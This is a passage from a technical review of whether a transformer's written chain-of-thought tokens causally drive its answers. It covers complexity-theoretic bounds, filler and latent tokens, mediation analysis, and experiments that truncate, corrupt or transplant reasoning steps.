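Li and colleagues simulate a circuit instead, with each reasoning token recording the output of one gate. Attention fetches the two values that the next gate needs, the MLP computes the gate's output, and the model writes it as a 0 or a 1. With $T$ tokens, a transformer with few layers can evaluate any circuit with up to $T$ gates, however deep it is, because writing a value back as input "resets the depth" of that value to zero, as Li and colleagues put it. This result needs only a fixed number of bits of precision, though it allows different weights for each input length. Each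 token in this construction carries only one bit, so the 17-bit limit doesn't cap how much serial computation a model can do if it can write enough tokens.

Very short chains add no computational power. Ten tokens that are each 0 or 1 can form only 1,024 different chains. A circuit could evaluate all of them in parallel, check which one the model would have written, and output the answer from that chain. The circuit would need to be much wider but no deeper. If the number of tokens grows like $\log n$, the number of possible chains grows like a power of $n$, so the circuit stays within the size TC⁰ allows. The method becomes impractical for longer chains, since 100 binary tokens can form about $10^{30}$ of them. Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier result for logarithmic chains had left room for a small gain, which this argument rules out.

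Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied tasks that look more like school mathematics. They proved that a transformer of constant size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve equations by writing out derivations in ordinary mathematical notation, without a special code.

All of these results say that suitable weights exist. He and colleagues proved statements about any transformer, whatever its training. For a given task, they define the ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach. A fixed number of forward passes amounts to such a circuit, and three results follow:

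- If someone replaces the chain with text that does not depend on its content, such as filler tokens, accuracy can be no higher than the ceiling.
- If a model with its chain beats the ceiling, then no shallow computation can produce chains that closely match the model's own. Its tokens must build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input.
- Once the chain is finished, a shallow circuit can read the answer from the question and the chain.

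The theorems need no unproved assumption, but they are informative only for tasks with a ceiling below 100%. The main example from He and colleagues is a version of the cup problem whose ceiling equals random guessing. That problem is complete for NC¹, so such a ceiling for TC⁰ circuits would imply that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The example therefore relies on the usual conjecture that they do.

### How long the chain has to be

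The results above show what a chain of a certain length makes possible, but it is harder to show that a shorter chain would not be enough. *Reasoning about Reasoning (2026)*, which studies how many reasoning tokens different problems need, notes that few lower bounds on this number are known. One is that any problem outside TC⁰ needs a chain that grows faster than $\log n$, which follows directly from the argument about logarithmic chains.

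Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved a stronger limit for a simplified transformer in which each attention head attends to exactly one position. To compute parity, such a transformer needs a chain whose length is at least proportional to that of the input. Their proof fixes some of the input bits, chosen so that every attention head attends only to fixed bits and the remaining bits no longer affect its output. If the chain were much shorter than the input, fixing a few more bits would determine every token in the chain and the answer, while leaving many input bits free. Flipping any free bit changes the parity, so the answer would be wrong for half of the possible values of the free bits.

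This proof does not depend on any unproven conjecture, but it does rely on the simplified attention, which cannot take averages and is weaker than real attention. Amiri and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on strings of up to 500 bits. Some chains gave the running parity after every bit, others after every second bit, every third bit and so on. The models learned the task if the chain skipped no more than about two out of every three steps.

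The benefit of chain of thought on parity is hard to explain by serial depth alone. Parity lies inside TC⁰, and researchers have found transformer weights that compute it in one forward pass. Yet in practice, transformers fail to learn it on long inputs unless they write out steps. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to training. In their account, every input bit affects the answer, so the weights must be extremely precise. A small change ruins them, and training rarely finds them. A chain of thought makes the task learnable by breaking the function into steps that each depend on a few tokens.

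### What filler tokens can add

Filler tokens, which theorists call padding or pause tokens, add width. Merrill and Sabharwal's *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰.

Their proof uses the fact that logical formulas can describe all problems in TC⁰. For example, a formula might be true when some condition holds for most pairs of positions $i$ and $j$ in the input. With $n$ positions there are $n^2$ such pairs, so the construction adds $n^2$ filler tokens and checks one pair at each. Formulas with $k$ variables need $n^k$ filler tokens. Each level of nesting in the formula takes one more layer, so the model's depth still limits which formulas it can evaluate.

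London and Kanade reached similar results by letting each filler token stand for a gate or a connection in a circuit. They proved that transformers with a fixed number of bits per number can solve only some of the problems in AC⁰ without filler tokens, but can solve all of them with filler tokens. At the higher precision, they could not prove that transformers without filler tokens are any weaker. For fixed precision, they also proved that polynomially many filler tokens cannot make up for missing layers, since for every depth there is a larger one that lets transformers solve more problems.

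A model that writes no tokens has to run some of its layers repeatedly to go beyond TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper shows that the number of repetitions acts as depth and the padding as width. *Looped Transformers (2026)*, a survey of such models, describes them the same way. A padded transformer that repeats these layers on the order of $\log n$ times can solve the cup problem.

In these theorems, filler tokens could help with a problem that splits into many independent parts, but not with one long sequence of dependent steps. The constructions may also need far more filler tokens than input tokens. For an input of 100 tokens, a formula with three variables already needs a million filler tokens. Weights that use the extra positions may also be hard to find. London and Kanade's small models learned to use these positions only with additional training labels.

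### Where the theorems stop

The theorems apply as inputs grow without limit, but a real question has a fixed length. The cafeteria problem takes one subtraction and one addition, and Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. No result in this literature rules out answering it, or most school-level word problems, directly. The large gain on GSM8K that Mehrafarin and colleagues measured therefore does not follow from the TC⁰ bound.

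An informal version of the depth argument may still apply. If a model has learned to subtract only in layers 15 to 25, it cannot do two dependent subtractions in one pass, even though 32 layers would be enough for both with different weights. Whether a model is limited in this way depends on its trained weights, so researchers have to examine those weights to find out.

One lower limit avoids conjectures altogether, but the numbers in it show how far theory can be from practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts (2026)* describes a 2024 theorem by Chen and colleagues about function composition, a series of table lookups in which each lookup needs the result of the one before. A transformer with $L$ layers, $H$ attention heads, head size $d$ and $p$ bits per number cannot solve a series of $L$ such steps in one pass if

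$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $n$ is the length of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, the product on the left is about 65,000, or $2^{16}$. Even for a model of that width with a single layer, where the right-hand side is $n^{1/16}$, the theorem would apply only to prompts of at least $2^{256}$ tokens. With 32 layers the exponent is so small that no conceivable prompt is long enough.

Even when suitable weights exist, training may also fail to find them. Parity is an example for direct answers, and the same problem arises with chains of thought. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data (2026)* proves, under the usual conjecture, that no transformer of fixed depth can solve a certain graph problem in a constant number of steps. A single layer is enough if the model writes out as many steps as it needs. As the title indicates, whether training on final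 answers leads a model to write those steps depends on the data. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the link between what transformers can express and what trained models do as a central challenge for the field.

### Whether the return has to go through a token

In the depth argument, a result gains serial depth because it goes back to the bottom layer. It passes through a token on the way, but the derivation doesn't require this. A system called Coconut uses the last hidden state as the input vector for the next position, instead of choosing a token and looking up its vector (Kshirsagar, 2026, *The Weight of Silence*). After a set number of these vectors, called continuous or latent thoughts, the model goes back to writing tokens and gives its answer.

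With $k$ such vectors, the longest path again has $(k+1)L$ steps. The channel is much wider, since a hidden state can hold thousands of times as many bits as a token. In principle, the vector could also represent several possible next steps at once, which is the main advantage Coconut's developers hoped for.

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compared written steps with Coconut and with looped transformers, which feed the hidden states at all positions back into the first layer and run the layers again. They represent a problem as a graph of small calculations, some of which depend on the results of others. A chain of thought can work through the graph one calculation at a time, so the number of tokens grows with the size of the graph. Either kind of latent system can do all calculations at the same level at once, so the number of rounds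 grows only with the graph's depth. This requires a larger model, because its vectors must hold many results at the same time. Under the usual assumptions about complexity classes, latent systems can solve more problems than a chain of thought of the same length if that length grows like $\log n$ or a fixed power of it.

Xu and Sato also found that written tokens have an advantage because they can be drawn at random. Later steps can use a randomly drawn token as a random number, which lets the model estimate quantities by sampling, such as the number of solutions to a large logical formula. The latent systems in the comparison have no source of randomness between output tokens, and some counting problems are thought to have good methods only when randomness is allowed. But a designer could presumably add random numbers to the vectors, so the advantage seems to come from how Xu and Sato define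 the systems rather than from something only tokens can provide.

Trained latent systems may not use their vectors this way. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion weights to use either written steps or five Coconut vectors. They then tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, replacing the steps or vectors for each question with those from another question. Swapping the written steps lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4% and changed 52.8% of its answers. When the vectors were swapped instead, 17.9% of answers changed, but accuracy stayed almost the same, going from 60.9% to 61.0%. In Falcon 3 7B, accuracy fell by 47 percentage points with swapped written steps and by about 3 with swapped vectors.

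Two things complicate this comparison. A written chain often names an answer, so a model that receives the wrong chain may simply copy the wrong letter. Many MMLU questions also test knowledge, for which five serial steps may not help much. The experiment shows that these models hardly used the content of their vectors on MMLU, but they might use it on a problem that needs those serial steps.

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) chose a task in which every step depends on the one before. The model starts with the first number in a list, then repeatedly multiplies by the next number, adds 1, and keeps only the remainder after division by 50. They trained a three-layer transformer with CODI, which teaches a model with six latent vectors to match the hidden state that a version of itself reaches by writing out the steps.

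On two-step problems, Liang and Pan could read the single intermediate result from the vectors with the logit lens. When they stopped the answer position from attending to the vectors and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%, so the model needed the information stored there. But activation patching suggested that the model had computed the intermediate result before any vector returned to the bottom layer, and used the first few vectors mainly to pass it on. Liang and Pan changed an input number that the intermediate result depends on, then restored single hidden states from the original run. Restoring the state at the marker before the first vector brought accuracy back to 100%. Accuracy was about 80% when they restored the state at the first vector, about 70% at the second, and zero at later vectors.

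The loop would have been more useful on longer series. With three steps, the model still formed both intermediate results, but with four or more, Liang and Pan could reliably find only the last one or two. They attribute this to a shortcut in the arithmetic. If the running value is multiplied by 10, only five remainders are possible, so most of the earlier history no longer matters and the model can rely on the last part of the series. Replacing 50 with a prime number removed the shortcut, because multiplying by anything except zero then keeps all values distinct. The model still did not switch to working through the steps one by one. Its accuracy dropped, and the intermediate results became hard or impossible to find.

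Kshirsagar tested the vectors of a 14-billion-parameter model trained to suggest chess moves. By the end of training, 61% of its suggested moves were legal. Replacing the vectors with random noise of the same size, or with one fixed vector for all positions, made no measurable difference. Removing them made the model slightly worse, and setting them to zero reduced the share of legal moves to 9%. The model needed nonzero vectors at those positions, but their content did not seem to matter. This is one researcher's study of a single model, and choosing a legal move may not take much serial computation.

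Looped transformers show that a returning vector can sometimes do what a written token does, although these studies might suggest otherwise. Xu and Sato trained them on a problem like the cups problem, with 64 rearrangements to combine. With two or four loops, accuracy was 0.8%, the rate for guessing one of 120 arrangements. With six loops, it was 100%. Models with a chain of thought also scored 0.8% with 8 or 16 written steps, and needed 32 to reach 100%. Merging 64 rearrangements in pairs takes exactly six rounds. Accuracy alone cannot prove that the loops work this way, but a model that did not use the vectors returned to its bottom layer would have gained nothing from the last two loops.

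## How to test whether tokens cause the answer

Readings (c) and (d) are causal claims, and comparing a CoT prompt with a direct prompt tests them poorly because too much changes at once. The CoT prompt gives the model a different instruction and makes it write more tokens, which adds hidden states at the new positions and possibly serial depth. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, points out that a better score could therefore come from the visible text, the hidden states or the extra computation. Medical statisticians handle such cases with mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not.

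### Direct and mediated effects

Let $P$ be the prompt (0 for direct, 1 for CoT), $C$ the reasoning tokens, and $Y$ the correctness of the answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The prompt can affect the answer in two ways. It changes which reasoning tokens the model generates, and it stays in the context, where the answer position can attend to it directly.

Write $Y(p, c)$ for the result when the model gets prompt $p$ and reasoning tokens $c$, even if it would never have written $c$ after $p$. $C(1)$ stands for the steps the model writes after the CoT prompt, and $C(0)$ for what it writes after the direct prompt, which should be nothing. Averages over questions and repeated runs then give three effects:

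$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= E[Y(1,C(1))] - E[Y(0,C(0))]\\
\text{direct} &= E[Y(1,C(0))] - E[Y(0,C(0))]\\
\text{mediated} &= E[Y(0,C(1))] - E[Y(0,C(0))]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here is an example with invented accuracies:

| | No steps | Steps the model wrote after the CoT prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompt | 10% | 80% (pasted in) |
| CoT prompt | 12% | 85% |

The total effect is 85 − 10 = 75 percentage points. The direct effect is 12 − 10 = 2 points and the mediated effect is 80 − 10 = 70, which add up to 72. The other 3 points are an interaction, because the CoT instruction adds 2 points without steps but 5 points with them (85 − 80).

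The interaction can also be counted as part of either of the other two effects. *Causation, mediation and explanation*, a review of a textbook by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, calls an effect "pure" if it excludes the interaction and "total" if it includes it. In the example, the pure and total direct effects are 2 and 5 points, and the pure and total indirect effects are 70 and 73. Both 2 + 73 and 5 + 70 make 75, so researchers who report an indirect effect need to specify whether it is pure or total.

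VanderWeele's full scheme has a fourth part, the reference interaction. Under the formula in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, this part is zero here if the model writes no steps after the direct prompt. But a model may still write some. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B wrote an average of 17 tokens after a direct prompt on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 34, and some of those replies probably contained steps.

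An interaction can also account for the entire effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then works with them to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero although the treatment works. The same would be true of a language model that scored 85% with its own steps after a CoT prompt and 10% in the other three conditions. The improvement would require both the instruction and the tokens, so it would be wrong to credit either alone. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that researchers too often treat the part of an effect due to interaction as a nuisance.

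A researcher can run all four combinations in the table on the same question with the same weights, whereas nobody can give a patient a drug and also observe what would have happened if the drug had left the proteins alone. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gets an answer without steps by starting the model's reply with "The final answer is:" and reading the probabilities of the possible answers. To get the 80% cell, a researcher pastes steps from one run into another.

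Without such interventions, good steps and right answers could go together for other reasons, such as an easy question making both more likely. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore draws a causal graph of instruction, chain of thought and answer, and uses interventions to test which links exist. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) adds a fourth variable for reasoning models, which often write a long private chain followed by a shorter explanation. Holding only the explanation fixed would leave most of the reasoning tokens free to vary.

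Published effects are often not comparable because studies use different treatments. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, treat the chain as a mediator but change the problem, not the instruction. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) measures the effect of a planted hint and finds that part of that effect passes through the chain even when the chain never mentions the hint. A large direct effect in either design would show that the answer position uses the question or the hint, but it wouldn't show what the instruction "think step by step" does.

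### Tokens and the states at their positions

The 70 mediated points include every effect of having the steps in the context. To test reading (d), a researcher would need to separate the effect of which tokens appear from the effect of what the layers compute at their positions. The two can't be fully separated, because attention draws only on keys and values, which are computed from hidden states, so all 70 points pass through those states. But a researcher can vary how much information the states contain.

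Suppose the attention mask stops the positions of the pasted steps from attending to the question, but lets the answer position attend to both. In the cafeteria problem, the state at the written "3" then could not contain 3 + 6, because the 6 appears only in the question. If accuracy fell from 80% to 60% (again an invented figure), 50 of the 70 points would need only the text of the steps. The other 20 would depend on combining the steps with the question at those positions, unless accuracy fell because the mask was unlike those used in training.

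*MEMENTO* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Its models write their reasoning in blocks and follow each block with a short summary, after which the software hides the block. The summary's keys and values were computed while the model could still attend to the block. In the test, the software kept each summary's tokens but recomputed their keys and values with the block hidden. The accuracy of an 8-billion-weight model on 30 competition mathematics problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

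The remaining text was the same in both conditions, so this is evidence against (d) for that model. However, that model always had the richer states during training, and an ordinary model might depend on them less. The two figures also come from different numbers of attempts per problem, 64 in the normal condition and 8 in the other.

Bürger and colleagues froze both the tokens and the hidden states of a chain. This separates the effect of the prompt from that of the chain, but not the effect of the tokens from that of the hidden states. They asked Qwen3-8B to choose among ten thyroid conditions and tested the effect of one extra fact about the patient. For each case, they took 1,000 chains that the model had written without that fact and found the point in each chain after which the model's most likely answer stopped changing. They then added the fact to the prompt and read the model's answer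 at that point.

When the chain was frozen, adding the patient's sex had only about 7% of its total effect, and adding an entry called "query on thyroxine" had about 14%. Most of the effect of these facts must therefore have passed through the chain, through different tokens or different states at the same tokens. A fact about a patient and an instruction to reason step by step may affect the answer in different ways, so these percentages cannot simply replace the invented ones above.

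### The possible comparisons

Boman proposes comparing a model's direct answer with its answers after four kinds of text: its own steps, correct steps supplied by a researcher, minimally corrupted steps, and irrelevant text of the same length. Boman reports no results, but most experiments in this field use some of these conditions. The table adds the other conditions needed to test readings (c) and (d).

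| Arm | Compare with | What changes | What stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoT prompt, immediate answer | Direct answer | The instruction | No steps in either |
| Direct prompt, the model's own steps pasted in | CoT prompt with the same steps | The instruction | Every token of the steps |
| Correct steps from elsewhere | The model's own steps | Wording, and any errors | The prompt |
| Minimally corrupted steps | The model's own steps | One number or word | The prompt, the length and all other tokens |
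| Irrelevant steps of equal length | The model's own steps | The content | The prompt and the number of tokens |
| Filler tokens | Direct answer | The number of positions | The prompt, and no written content |
| Same tokens, transplanted hidden states | The same run without the transplant | The hidden states at the steps | The prompt and every token |
| Steering, immediate answer | Direct answer | One direction in the hidden states | The prompt, and no steps |

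No single test is enough to show what caused an answer. Boman calls a system sensitive to an intervention if the intervention changes its error rate, but adds that this does not make the altered stage the unique root cause. For instance, if pasting in steps corrects an answer, the original error could still have come from misreading a number in the question that the steps happened to restate.

Wang sets a high standard for showing that the text itself affects the answer. An experiment should keep serial computation the same and change only what the text says. A relevant change should then alter the answer, and the same amount of computation without that content should not help as much. The answer should also not be fixed in the model's hidden states before the text states it.

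The condition about equal computation is hard to meet. By the depth argument, filler tokens that a researcher supplies add no serial depth, although Wang cites their benefits to support the view that gains come from serial computation in general. Irrelevant steps do not solve the problem either, since any serial work in them concerns another question. A researcher can change "3" to "4" without changing the amount of computation, but cannot remove all relevant content from the steps without losing the serial depth that was useful for this question.

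### What would count for or against each reading

The non-trivial form of reading (c) is that the CoT instruction only makes step-like tokens more probable. Having the model answer immediately after each prompt tests part of this. A difference of 2 points, as in the invented example, would support (c), while a jump from 10% to 40% would count strongly against it. A large gap between the two prompts when both have the same steps would also count strongly against it.

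A large mediated effect supports (c) less strongly than it appears to, because the instruction might put the model into a state in which it writes better steps. That benefit would be included in the 70 mediated points, since it passes through the tokens. One could check this by pasting only an opening such as "First," after the direct prompt and letting the model write the rest. If the resulting steps were as good as those after a CoT prompt, the instruction would have done little more than get the model to start writing steps.

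Steering can also test (c), but only if the model has to answer immediately. He, Xiong and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at only the first token of its reply to a direct prompt, and the average reply on GSM8K grew from 17 to 83 tokens. Any accuracy gain in such a run could come from the steps the model then wrote. A gain without written steps would show that an internal state can improve accuracy without them, but it would count against (c) only if removing that state after a CoT prompt also reduced the gain from CoT.

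Most edits to the text cannot test (d), because changing a token also changes the hidden states. If changing "3" to "4" changes the answer from 9 to 10, the written step matters, but we would expect that whether (d) is true or false. It is more informative to keep the tokens the same and transplant hidden states from another question. If the transplant makes no difference, that supports (d). If the answer moves towards the other question's answer, (d) is false in that case. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found such a shift with cached states at rows of dots. A drop in accuracy alone would be ambiguous, since a transplant can also damage the computation.

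Testing a model with filler tokens can also give evidence against (d). A row of dots is the same for every question, so if it helps, the likely reason is what the layers compute at those positions. If filler does not help, we can conclude little, because the problem may need serial steps or the model may never have learned to use the extra positions.

### Where such tests go wrong

A finished chain usually contains the answer, so a model can score well by copying it. If the pasted steps for the cafeteria problem end in "3 + 6 = 9", the 80% in the example may mostly measure copying. The same problem complicated the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues swapped written steps between exam questions. To test for copying, researchers can cut the chain before the answer appears. Bürger and colleagues, for instance, cut each chain at 20 evenly spaced points and forced an answer at each one. But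 a shorter chain also leaves the model more work, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model was only copying.

Edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, and off-policy if not. Sentences written by hand or by other models are off-policy. To get on-policy replacements, the researchers sampled many continuations from the model at the same point and kept those with the meaning they wanted. These had much larger effects on the model's decisions than off-policy sentences, so an edit may have no effect just because it doesn't fit the text around it.

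This remedy works less well for arithmetic errors. A model that subtracts reliably will almost never write "23 − 20 = 4", however often a researcher resamples, and the errors it does make will come mostly from questions it finds hard. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) instead adds small random offsets to the numbers, which leaves the wording intact but often makes the arithmetic visibly false.

A third problem is that a model may be able to reach the same answer in several ways. If someone deletes "23 − 20 = 3", the question still contains 23 and 20, and the model can subtract again. The deletion would then not change the answer, even if the model had used the written 3 in the original run. Macar and colleagues found that deleted ideas often came back later in the chain, so they resample until the idea no longer appears and count how many attempts this takes. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* also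 alters the steps around the one under study, which makes it harder for the model to get the same information from the rest of the chain.

Differences in format can also be mistaken for differences in reasoning. After a CoT prompt, a model may be about to write "Let's", so a forced answer at that point could be poor because it interrupts the reply. Length limits can also cut a reply short. On a set of difficult science questions, He, Xiong and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 32.8% with a direct prompt to 18.8% with a CoT prompt. The CoT replies averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, which suggests that most of them hit a limit of about 512, possibly before the model had given an answer. He, Xiong and colleagues also warn that the average difference between hidden states under the two prompts mixes reasoning with format and wordiness, so steering a model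 by adding this difference may change little except the style of its reply.

### The Brown University study

The most awkward problem is that an edit may change the mechanism it is supposed to measure. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University, found evidence of this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers had the model add two three-digit numbers because it might manage this with or without written steps.

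Kang and colleagues put 256 such problems into one fixed format. For 111 + 435, the chain first splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5. It then gives "111 + 400 = 511", "511 + 30 = 541" and "541 + 5 = 546", and states the sum twice more before the answer.

The first experiment tested how changing one number affected the next result. If the second 511 becomes 611, for example, a model that adds the written numbers should continue with 641. Across five kinds of step, the model followed the change in 39.3% of cases on average, but in only 21.1% for the step that adds the tens.

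That low figure is misleading because 511 appears twice, once as a result and once at the start of the next addition. When Kang and colleagues changed only the first copy, the next result changed in 9.4% of cases, and when they changed only the second, it changed in 21.1%. When they changed both, the next result changed to match every time. Editing only one copy could therefore have suggested that the model hardly used the number.

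The final answer followed the same pattern. Changing only the last written copy of the sum never altered the answer, but changing the last two altered it in 99.2% of cases. When the sum at the end of the third addition was changed, the model copied the altered number into the next sentence about half the time. Kang and colleagues conclude that in the other half of cases the model had already determined the answer independently of the chain. That is possible, but "541 + 5" was still in the text, so the model could also have repeated the addition.

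The second experiment let the model continue freely after an error. Kang and colleagues labelled 60 continuations by hand and used another language model to label all 3,072.

| What the model did after the error | By hand (60) | By language model (3,072) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to the answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added a step that cancelled the error | 10.0% | 15.7% |
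| Kept the error in the steps but gave the right answer | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one case where the model cancelled an inserted error, the problem was 252 + 175 and the error was a 500 in place of 100. The model continued with "− 325", which brings the total back to 427. That number is hard to explain unless the model had some access to the right answer, or to the 175 it needed to add. The explicit corrections are harder to interpret, because the model may have checked the written arithmetic or compared the result with an answer it had already computed. Many studies count how often the final answer stays the same after an inserted error and treat this as a sign that the model ignores its steps. That measure would misclassify a model that read its steps and fixed the errors.

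The other two experiments used the step that adds the tens to examine why the model so often resisted a change. Kang and colleagues first replaced the hidden state at the edited position, one layer at a time, with the state from a run on a different sum where the new number was correct. When they replaced it in layers 5 to 19, the model mostly followed the new number. Replacements in earlier or later layers mostly left the original result in place. They suggest that the early layers detect a mismatch with the rest of the chain, and that a replacement after those layers avoids detection. In the late layers, the change comes too late to affect the result.

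This also bears on (d), because the hidden state at the position mattered more than the token, at least for the next number in the chain. A visible 611 usually did not change the next result, but a visible 511 with the mid-layer state of a 611 usually did.

The last experiment froze the model's attention. Normally, a layer recomputes the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ for every input, so an edit can shift attention away from the edited number. Kang and colleagues recorded the weights from 20 other additions without errors and imposed them on the 256 edited runs. The model then followed the edit in 73.3% of cases, up from 21.1% when attention could shift. When they instead imposed weights from 20 additions that did contain an edit, the figure was 14.7%, so freezing attention cannot by itself explain the increase. In unedited runs, the model probably relies on this number far more than the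 first experiment suggested.

Kang and colleagues also removed a direction that other researchers had linked to backtracking, which they take to represent something like doubt. This raised the figure from 21.1% to 56.6%, while removing random directions of similar size had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between edited and unedited states barely pointed in the doubt direction, and they call the result inconclusive.

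Normal attention weights generally made the model follow edits more often, but not at every step. For the sentence that first restates the sum, both sets of frozen weights made it follow edits less often. Freezing attention could also activate a route that the model does not normally use. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which altering hidden states did this. The main evidence comes from one model on easy sums. On a problem too hard to solve without written steps, the model would have fewer other routes to the right answer, although it could still check and repair each small step.

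## What happens when the written steps are changed

Kang and colleagues studied sums that their model could probably do without written steps, and many of their edits left its answers unchanged. Other researchers have edited chains of thought on many other tasks, with results ranging from answers that hardly ever change to accuracy close to zero. The choice of problems explains much of this range. The results also depend on whether the model has to answer immediately after the edit or can keep writing.

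### Truncation, mistakes and paraphrase

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the chains of thought that a 175-billion-parameter chat model wrote for eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 chains per question, which averaged about four sentences each.

One experiment stopped each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from there. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from that point. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find the share of all the people who have at least four, which is 7.2%. When the second model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not an option. It then chose 4.67%, although the correct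 answer was slightly closer to 6%.

The table shows five of the eight tasks. The last two columns give the approximate share of answers that differed from the original, averaged over all positions of the cut or mistake.

| Task | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Different answer after a cut | Different answer after a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
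| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

Written steps can change a model's answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, the steps changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so they must have made nearly as many answers wrong as they corrected.

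Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the chain of thought carried useful information beyond its meaning. Another model paraphrased the opening sentences of the chain without access to the question, and the original model continued from the paraphrase. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks.

Larger models depended less on their steps. On seven of the eight tasks, writing steps changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, the steps changed fewer answers when the model was larger or the sum was shorter. This is probably because a model has less use for written steps when it can answer without them.

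Lanham and colleagues cite an analysis by Leo Gao, also from 2023, of how much each token in a chain matters. Gao used Shapley values, which average each token's contribution across different combinations of the other tokens, and found that some tokens mattered much more than others. Later studies follow both works in making small changes to the numbers in a chain.

### Swapping and scrambling whole chains

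The mediation study in *Making Reasoning Matter* swapped complete chains between similar questions. For the question of whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, GPT-4 wrote a variant that replaced Vulcan with Neptune, and the researchers collected steps for both. Pairing the Vulcan question with the Neptune steps gives the indirect effect, the loss of accuracy when only the steps change. Pairing the Neptune question with the Vulcan steps gives the direct effect.

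On GSM8K, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 percentage points and a direct effect of 1.0. For GPT-4 the figures were 21.0 and 30.0, so the stronger model relied less on the steps and more on the question. On StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, however, GPT-4 had the larger indirect effect, at 40.0 points compared with 15.3 for ChatGPT.

In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao and colleagues randomly replaced the digits in GPT-3.5's chains of thought and then had it answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 1.8% on GSM8K and from 45.4% to zero on multiplication, but barely changed on addition of long numbers, from 78.2% to 76.4%. Giving the model correct steps raised GSM8K accuracy to 100% but did not help with addition.

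On addition, accuracy fell to 22.8% when the researchers kept GPT-3.5's own steps but added a remark to the prompt that a certain wrong sum was correct. The same kind of remark had no measurable effect on GSM8K. So the model took its answers mostly from the rest of the prompt on addition, but mostly from the written steps on GSM8K.

### Tokens as program variables

If written tokens carry intermediate results, overwriting one should produce a specific wrong answer that a researcher can calculate in advance. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested this with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model that they trained separately on two tasks, one of which was multi-digit multiplication. The model began to fail at multiplying two three-digit numbers when trained to answer directly, but was nearly perfect when trained to write the steps.

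The other task was to find the path through a grid of numbers with the largest sum, moving only right or down. The usual method, dynamic programming, fills in a second grid with the largest sum for reaching each cell, and this second grid was the chain of thought. Each value in it is the larger of the values above and to the left, plus the cell's own number from the first grid.

Zhu and colleagues first cut the multiplication chains down to their results, so that "7*2=14, digit 4, carry 1" became "7*2 4 1". Models trained on these shorter chains did about as well as those trained on the full ones, and sometimes better. The researchers then stored several digits in a single special token, with an input vector that encoded their values. This made almost no difference on multiplication but lowered accuracy by 9% on four-by-five grids, where the numbers are larger.

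This compression had a limit. When the researchers merged neighbouring cells of a five-by-five grid, the model had to do up to three times as much work between tokens. It still handled values of one or two digits, but its accuracy on larger values fell to nearly zero. This is roughly what we would expect from the depth argument, since each token gives the model only one more pass through its layers.

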